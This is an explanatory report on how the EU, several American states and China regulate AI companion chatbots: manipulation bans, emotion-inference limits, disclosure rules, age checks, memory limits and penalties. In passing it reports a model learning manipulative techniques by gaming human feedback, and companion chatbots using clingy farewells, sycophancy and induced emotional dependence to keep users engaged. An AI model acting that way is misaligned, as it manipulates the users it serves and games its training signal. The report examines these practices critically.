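The AI Act bans manipulation only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, these materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing their ability to decide, and this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain that the ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation. For example, a model might learn manipulative techniques by gaming human feedback, as happened with the simulated users. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental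 and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

A chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to commit fraud is a clear violation, according to DLA Piper (2025). Clingy farewells from a companion chatbot are a much harder case, because a regulator would have to link them to significant harm, and a few extra messages are unlikely to qualify. A separate ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it doesn't list loneliness.

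The Act also bans systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets this as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, but not from text alone. A call centre therefore may not use voice analysis to detect anger in its staff. It may analyse customers' voices for anger, but must tell them that the system is operating.

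The July 2026 amendments left these bans in place. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added bans, effective 2 December, on systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The amendments also delayed the requirement to mark AI-generated content for older systems, but *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay didn't cover the requirement that chatbots identify themselves.

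That duty requires providers to tell people, by the start of their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* reproduces the wording of the exception, which applies when this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says providers should interpret this exception narrowly. A voice agent would probably have to identify itself even if it answers the phone as quickly as a person does. The Act doesn't require a reminder later in the conversation.

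Breaking the disclosure rule can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and using a banned practice can bring one of up to €35 million or 7%. National authorities do most of the enforcement, and anyone may complain to them about a banned practice. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* calls this arrangement "highly fragmented and decentralized".

### American states

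California's SB 243 applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Mondaq's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now In Effect* (2026) lists the exclusions, which include most customer-service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants. Operators must disclose that the companion is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal users. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the child at least every three hours that the companion isn't human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

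New York's first law requires a notice at the start of a conversation with a companion and at least every three hours after that, for adults as well as minors. Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards For AI Companions Are Now In Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. The three-hour reminder only reaches people in long sessions. Someone who talks to a companion for an hour every night spends 365 hours a year with it but sees only the notice at the start of each conversation.

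The newer laws regulate the design itself, mainly for children. Adam's Law, signed in September 2026 as SB 1119, replaces SB 243's rules for minors. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026), the law's default settings limit a child to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. They also turn off notifications and, with some exceptions for older teenagers, long-term memory. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also assess the risks to children before releasing a new companion and submit to independent audits, according to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026).

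New York's second law prohibits 12 kinds of feature for users under 18. The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* (2026) reports that a companion may not suggest that it is human or feels emotion, imply a personal relationship with the child, or engage in "flattery or sycophancy", which the law doesn't define. In the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026), the policy analyst Justine Gluck says this raises questions about where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. A cautious company might block even deserved praise, such as telling a child that her essay has improved.

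The law also stops a companion from using what a child said about her health or personal life in an earlier session. This makes it harder to exploit her weak points, but it also means the companion can't ask on Tuesday about the bullying she described on Monday. California's law makes a similar trade by turning memory off by default. Both laws limit how a companion models the user as well as the character it plays.

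These laws depend on knowing who is a child. According to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026), New York will not accept a user's own statement of age as the only check, so adults may have to give up some privacy to prove their age. States can also use older laws. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection laws, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

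### China

China's rules on AI companion services apply to adults as well as children. Five government agencies issued them in April 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026). TechRadar's *Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful* quotes a ban on services that "excessively cater to users" or induce emotional dependence or addiction. The rules also restrict romantic AI relationships for children and require safety evaluations of companion services.

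Providers must identify users at risk and respond to emergencies. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that they must offer a convenient way to leave. This is the most direct legal answer to companion apps that try to stop users from ending a conversation. However, to find users at risk, a provider has to monitor intimate conversations and estimate people's emotional states, and these estimates can be wrong or abused.

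Some large companies withdrew features instead of adapting them. The South China Morning Post reported in July 2026 that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like agents that users had customised. This removes the risk of dependence on those agents, but users also lose them abruptly, and Replika's users described that kind of loss as grief.

When a companion disappears or changes suddenly, the people who lose most may be those the rules are meant to protect. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study in which companion use was most strongly associated with wellbeing among very lonely people, though this doesn't show that companions improved their wellbeing. A regulator could reduce the harm by requiring companies to give notice before a companion disappears, let users save old conversations and change its behaviour gradually.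 Companies could then compare users who had a gradual ending with users who had a sudden one to find out whether the gradual ending helped.
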